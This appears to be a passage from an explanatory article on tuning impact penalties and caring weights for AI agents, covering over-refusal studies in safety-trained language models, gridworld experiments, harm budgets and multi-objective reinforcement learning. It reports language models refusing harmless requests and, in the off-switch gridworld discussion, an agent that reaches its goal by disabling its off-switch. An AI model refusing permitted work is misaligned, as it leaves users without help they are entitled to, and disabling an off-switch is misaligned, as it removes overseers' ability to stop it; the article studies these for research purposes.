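Paliskara and colleagues then told the agents to insist on a same-day appointment, to act on information from other callers, and to book before ending the call. They didn't tell the agents to care more about other people's patients. Success rose to 95 per cent for Opus 5 and 92 per cent for Sonnet 5, well above the coordinators' rates, though the coordinators didn't have these instructions.

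In the computing-budget experiment, adding a team leader helped. The leader had no jobs of its own and was told to maximise the total value of the work. This comes closer to adding a weight on others' welfare, but it also made one agent responsible for setting priorities, and the experiment can't separate the two effects.

### Is refusing a harmless request a form of inaction?

Language models trained to refuse harmful requests also refuse some harmless ones, such as a question about how to kill a computer process. This over-refusal looks like the inaction of an agent with a high penalty on impact. Chen, Hao and colleagues (2026) came closest to testing a range of penalties in *Revisiting Over-refusal in Safety-aligned Large Language Models*. They trained Llama-2-7B-Chat, a small model from 2023, with three different weights on the harmful examples in its training data. The last row of the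 table shows a change in method at full weight.

| Weight on harmful examples | Harmless requests answered, average of five tests | Harmful requests handled safely, two tests |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 87.5% | 86% and 88% |
| 0.75 | 86.9% | 91% and 94% |
| 1 | 85.5% | 96% and 98% |
| 1, with altered updates | 87.4% | 95% and 98% |

Doubling the weight led the model to refuse two more harmless requests in every hundred and to handle about ten more harmful ones safely. The change was gradual and the model came nowhere near inaction, but this result covers only a narrow range of weights.

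In *Reasoning as an Adaptive Defense for Safety*, Kim, Tajwar and colleagues (2025) covered a wider range by varying the share of harmful prompts in training from 10 to 90 per cent. As the share rose, models trained by reinforcement learning became safer but also refused more harmless requests. Models trained to imitate example answers hardly changed.

When Kim and colleagues trained a model only on harmful prompts, it began to refuse almost by default, even when a request was harmless. Its reward depended only on avoiding harmful content, so a refusal or even a blank answer could earn the full reward. This is the nearest match to inaction under an impact penalty. Doing the task earns no reward, so G in the G/D threshold is zero and any penalty is enough to stop the agent from acting.

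When training does reward helpfulness, a model that always recognised harmless requests would have no reason to refuse them, however high the weight on avoiding harm. The weight matters only when the model is unsure. Like the car that waited when a collision seemed too likely, it should then refuse above a certain probability of harm. If helping is worth G for a harmless request and does harm H, weighted by λ, for a harmful one, and refusing scores zero, that limit is

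G/(G + λH)

If G and H are equal, the model refuses when the probability of harm is above 67 per cent at λ = 0.5, 50 per cent at λ = 1 and 10 per cent at λ = 9. A higher penalty makes the model refuse at a lower probability of harm, but it still answers requests that it rates as certain to be harmless. The delivery robot, by contrast, stayed at home even though it had exact information about what each delivery would change.

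The last row of Chen and colleagues' table also suggests that many refusals come from confusion rather than from weighing harm against benefit. They found that training on harmful examples makes the model more likely to refuse harmless requests that sound risky. When they removed the overlapping part from the updates for those harmless requests, the model answered almost as many of them as it had at half the weight and stayed about as safe as before. *Deactivating Refusal Triggers* (2026) likewise traces over-refusal to wording that harmless requests share with harmful ones.

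More training can increase refusals without making the model noticeably safer. In *Addressing Over-Refusal in LLMs with Competing Rewards* (2026), the safety of a model's answers levelled off early, while its answers to harmless requests kept getting less helpful. But safety and helpfulness don't have to conflict. When Chen and colleagues gave a newer model, Qwen3-8B, ordinary safety training that included risky-sounding but harmless requests, it answered slightly more harmless requests and handled harmful ones at least as safely.

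A refusal also leaves the user without help. A weight on others' welfare would count that loss if W included the user, but an impact penalty usually wouldn't. A model can often avoid choosing between refusing and fully complying by answering the safe part of a request. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (2025) describes training that rewards answers for being both safe and helpful, which favours the equivalent of the robot's detour.

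## Can a weight found in one setting be used in another?

A published weight helps in a new setting only if it falls within that setting's useful range, and some settings have no useful range. A designer using an impact penalty can check this by calculating two limits.

### When does a useful penalty exist?

Suppose that an agent can do its task carefully, do it carelessly, or do nothing. The careful plan earns G more than idling and causes D units of measured change. The careless plan earns more, G′, and causes more change, D′. Idling changes nothing. The designer needs a λ that meets two conditions:

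- The careful plan beats the careless one: λ > (G′ − G)/(D′ − D)
- The careful plan beats doing nothing: λ < G/D

Some λ meets both only if the first limit is below the second. Multiplying out, this is true exactly when

G/D > G′/D′

The careful plan must therefore earn more per unit of change than the careless one. If it causes half as much change but earns less than half as much, an agent won't choose it at any value of λ.

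The range of λ that works is wide in the box-pushing gridworld, which Krakovna and colleagues also used. The goal is worth 50 points and each step loses 1. Suppose idling loses 100 points, the route that traps the box in a corner takes 5 steps and counts as 2 units of change, and the route that leaves it movable takes 7 steps and counts as 1 unit. Then G is 143 and G′ is 145, so any λ between 2 and 143 works.

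In the same gridworld, a measure that counts every irreversible push as the same amount of change leaves no useful range of weights, because D′ − D is then zero. Krakovna and colleagues tried eight penalties from 0.1 to 300 with such a measure, and even with the best penalty, the agent did no better than one that pushes the box into the corner.

A range can also be empty because there is no careful way to do the task. In Turner's off-switch gridworld, for example, the agent can reach its goal only by disabling the switch.

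### Starting high and lowering the penalty

A designer who doesn't know the limits could start with a penalty so high that the agent does nothing, then lower it until the agent does something useful. Armstrong and Levinstein (2017), in *Low Impact Artificial Intelligences*, call this the most obvious option but doubt that it is safe. Turner recommends this method for attainable utility preservation (AUP) because it reduces the risk of deploying an agent that isn't cautious enough.

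The procedure relies on useful plans appearing before harmful ones. As λ falls, the first plan to beat idling is the one with the highest ratio of G to D, so the careful plan comes first exactly when a useful range exists. In the box gridworld, the agent would start moving at λ = 143 and take the careful route. In the off-switch gridworld, the basic AUP agent would first reach the goal once λ fell below 1, by disabling the switch. A designer waiting for the agent to complete its task would stop there and think the search had succeeded.

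A bad measure of change can cause the same mistake. If the delivery robot's penalty ignored flowers, crossing the garden would earn 10 for only 2 units of change, a ratio of 5. The detour's ratio is 4, so the robot would start work by driving across the garden.

The steps must also be small enough not to skip the safe range. Armstrong and Levinstein imagine a designer who lowers the penalty a million times while the AI does nothing, then lowers it once more and makes the AI dangerous. If each step divides λ by a fixed factor, it can't skip the safe range as long as that factor is no larger than the range's upper limit divided by its lower limit. That ratio is about 70 in the box gridworld and 40 for the delivery robot, whose safe range runs from 0.1 to 4.

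But suppose the robot's penalty also counts 70 units of tyre marks on either route. The useful range of λ shrinks to between 0.1 and 0.111. A designer who starts at 1 and keeps halving λ will see the robot stay at home at 0.125 and cross the garden at 0.0625. To be sure of finding a value at which the robot takes the detour, the designer would have to lower λ by no more than 10 per cent at a time, and would have no way of knowing this beforehand.

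Finally, the designer must be able to try a value of λ safely. In a gridworld, a box in the corner goes back to its place when the episode restarts. Outside a simulation, the designer may learn that λ is too low only after the agent has done something irreversible. That could happen in real versions of either the box or the off-switch gridworld, although in the box gridworld the search would reach the careful route first.

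The agent must also have discovered the careful plan, which is unlikely if it has spent its whole training idle under a high penalty. The designer could instead train a new agent for each value of λ, raising the penalty gradually during training, as Turner and colleagues did in SafeLife. Each agent would behave carelessly early in training, so this is safe only in a simulation.

Armstrong and Levinstein's main objection is that there may be no safe range. They measure impact against a world where nobody switched the AI on. If the AI does anything noticeable, people may report and discuss it, which could affect economic policy or the future development of AI. Every useful plan then has a large D, and "the AI must either do nothing, or have a large impact."

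They suggest exempting the intended effect from the penalty. In one example, two AIs each calculate one of the two coordinates for aiming a laser at an approaching asteroid. Each AI's penalty considers only worlds in which the other is switched off. The laser misses in those worlds anyway, so giving the correct coordinate has little impact, but together the two coordinates deflect the asteroid. The exemption reduces D for the useful plan and so raises the upper limit on λ. It stops working if the AIs can observe each other, because each then sees that the other is switched on.

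### Do published values carry over?

Krakovna and colleagues chose a separate value of λ for each combination of penalty and gridworld, picking the one with the highest average on a hidden score that measured both task performance and safety. A designer outside a simulation usually has no such score, and one who did could train the agent on it directly.

AUP's weight is easier to transfer, because scaling the penalty gave Turner's agents the same upper limit, λ = 1, in different gridworlds. But the limit would have been 50 if reaching the goal had earned 50 points instead of 1.

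No single λ suited all of Turner's gridworlds, even with the same reward and algorithm. The basic agent needed a λ below 1 to get past the crate and one above 1 to leave the off-switch alone. A λ that works with one discount factor may also be too high with a lower one. When Turner lowered the discount factor, the agent's prospects depended more on its immediate surroundings, so the penalty for merely moving around went up.

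Caring weights transfer better than λ in one respect. When the agent's return and others' welfare are in the same unit, a weight of 1 treats everybody's welfare equally, so a designer can choose it on principle. λ has no equivalent, because a unit of change has no fixed value to anyone.

A caring weight that makes an agent help in one setting may not do so in another. An agent returned the key in Craft World at any weight above 1/90, while the garden robot needed a weight of at least 2.5 to build its fence. The threshold depends on the size of the favour in each gridworld. If returning the key had taken ten more steps, the threshold would have been 11/90.

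*SocialJax* (2025), a set of games for testing cooperation, applied the same social value orientation angles in all its environments. Agents earned the least at 0° (selfish) and the most at 90° (altruistic). This suggests that the direction of the effect carries over between games, though it may not always, since an earlier study found that sharing rewards slightly reduced total welfare in the game Externality Mushrooms. A designer would also need to know the angle at which behaviour changes in each game.

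A procedure for choosing λ may be easier to reuse than a specific value. *Algorithm Distillation for Safe In-Context Reinforcement Learning* (2026) tested eight fixed multipliers from 0.3 to 1,000, each a penalty per unit of safety cost. For each environment, the upper limit was the largest tested value up to which agents kept more than 75 per cent of the return they earned with no penalty. Among the values up to that limit that didn't clearly reduce the return, it chose the one with the fewest safety violations.

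The procedure failed in CarGoal, a navigation task for a simulated car. Even a multiplier of 0.3 reduced the return too much, but the researchers used it because it came closest. A useful value may exist below 0.3, or there may be none.

They also tried a method that adjusts the multiplier, λ, as the agent works. On average, λ peaked at between 25 and 46 per cent of the environment's upper limit. Expressing λ as a share of this limit may therefore make environments easier to compare. But the researchers also used the limit to set how fast λ could change and how high it could go, which accounts for some of the similarity between environments.

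### Setting a budget instead of a weight

Designers can avoid transferring a weight by setting a budget for harm and letting the multiplier adjust to it. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, describes the multiplier as a learned penalty that rises when the agent exceeds its budget and falls when it stays within it. *SafeDojo* (2026) uses this approach to train models that control robots from camera images and written instructions. It does so because results with a fixed penalty depend heavily on the λ the designer picks. It also puts task reward and safety cost on comparable scales before combining them, which reduces the effect of their units.

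According to the textbook, the multiplier can oscillate. Jumps in behaviour make this likely. Suppose the delivery robot, without the tyre marks, has a budget of 10 units of change per day. When λ is below 0.1, the robot crosses the garden and causes 22 units, so λ rises. When λ is above 0.1, it takes the detour and causes 2 units, so λ falls. The robot ends up crossing the garden on two days out of five, which averages 10 units a day. This meets the budget, but the neighbour would probably still object to the crossings.

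More responsive controllers can reduce the swings, but they can't create a plan that causes exactly 10 units of change. The designer still has to choose the budget. That may be easier than choosing λ, since the neighbour can understand "ten flowers a day", but a budget that is generous in one garden may be too strict for a task that can't be done without more damage.

### One policy for every weight

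Another way to avoid choosing a weight in advance is to train a single policy that takes the weights as an input, so the user can change them without retraining the agent. *Controllability in preference-conditioned multi-objective reinforcement learning* (de las Heras Molins, Yalcinkaya and colleagues, 2026) tests whether such agents behave according to the weights they are given.

They used three video games, each with three objectives, and ran the trained agent at 30 weightings. For each objective, they calculated the rank correlation between its weight and the agent's return on it. A correlation of 1 means that a higher weight always goes with a higher return, −1 means that it always goes with a lower return, and 0 means no consistent relationship.

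| Game | Rank correlation between weight and return |
|---|---|
| Tetris | combos 0.87, dropping pieces 0.73, rotating pieces 0.70 |
| Snake | food −0.16, corpses −0.66, deaths 0.96 |
| MOBA, a team battle game | deaths 0.52, experience 0.74, towers 0.06 |

When de las Heras Molins and colleagues switched all the weight to rotation halfway through a game of Tetris, the agent soon began to rotate pieces much more often. In Snake, raising the weight on corpses tended to lower the return from them, which the researchers take as a hint that the reward was badly designed. Because the three weights add up to 1, raising one lowers the others, so even a perfect agent might not reach a correlation of 1 between a weight and its return.

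Standard measures did not detect these failures. Hypervolume, which scores a set of results on quality and variety, was highest in Snake and MOBA for an agent that ignored the weights. The researchers picked the best of their training runs for each game, so an agent from a typical run may respond to the weights less reliably than the table suggests.

*On Preference Coverage Collapse from Hindsight Relabeling in Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes how hindsight relabelling can make training go wrong. This method replaces the weights the agent was asked to follow with weights that match what it achieved. A simulated one-legged robot that falls over after a few dozen steps achieves much the same trade-off whatever weights it was asked to follow, so after relabelling, the policy is trained on only a narrow range of weights from that episode. Similarly, a clumsy delivery robot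 that always hit the flowers would get very little practice at high caring weights.

Transferring such agents to new environments is harder still. Teoh, Varakantham and Vamplew (2025), in *On Generalization Across Environments In Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*, trained agents on randomly varied versions of six domains. They scored the range of good trade-offs the agents could offer in each test environment, with 1 meaning it matched the best known range. The best method scored 0.66 in a lunar-landing task, 0.56 with a hopping robot, 0.37 in a grid with lava and 0.07 in Super Mario Bros.

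The hopping robot shows why a weight may fail to transfer, though none of those objectives was anybody else's welfare. Teoh and colleagues scored the robot in every environment by the same formula, which combined forward speed, control effort and staying upright. On normal ground, the policy with the best score put a high weight on speed. On slippery ground, the best policy balanced speed against the height of the robot's torso, and in an even harder version, the best policy gave most weight to torso height and low effort. Teoh and colleagues suggest that there may be no single weighting that is best everywhere.

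If the robot always found its best policy, the formula's own weights would give the highest score in every environment. Other weights did better because they made good behaviour easier to learn. A designer who tunes a caring weight until an agent behaves well may likewise be correcting for a weakness in its training, and that correction may not work in another environment.

### What a sweep should report

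Researchers who test many weights can make their results reusable by publishing the agent's own return and others' welfare separately for every policy they find. Other designers can then calculate c/b for each switch and convert it to other units. They can't do this from a weighted score, because it combines the two values. Designers also need to know the unit of each return, the discount factor, the number of bystanders, and whether W was their total or average welfare.

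Describing the policy on either side of each switch is just as useful. A designer learns little from knowing only that the agent changed at a weight of 2, but one who also knows that the robot took a detour below 2 and stopped making deliveries above it can judge whether the new setting offers similar plans.

The spacing of the weights limits how precisely a sweep can locate a switch. If behaviour changes between weights of 10 and 30, the switch could be anywhere in that interval, so researchers should report the interval. They can search more efficiently than with evenly spaced weights by training at a low and a high weight, calculating c/b between the two resulting policies, and training next at the weight equal to that ratio. If this produces a better policy, they repeat the calculation on each side of it. If not, that weight is the transition point.

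For the delivery robot with its original four plans, training at weights of 0 and 10 gives "ignore" and "abandon the task". The c/b for these two plans is 12/25, or 0.48, and training at that weight gives the detour. The next two weights to try are 0.1 and 2. No better plan appears at either, so they are the exact transition points, found with five weights in total. A sweep from 0 to 10 in steps of 0.5 would use 21 weights and show only that the first switch happens below 0.5.

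This method relies on agents finding their best policies, so researchers should train several agents at each weight and publish the result of every run. Wainwright and Eckersley's results for static SafeLife levels come from a single trained agent for each task and penalty. They report the spread between plays of different levels, which doesn't show how much a second training run might have differed. Researchers can also use the repeated runs to check whether raising the caring weight ever lowers others' welfare by more than the spread between runs. Such a drop would be a sign of faulty training or a faulty W.
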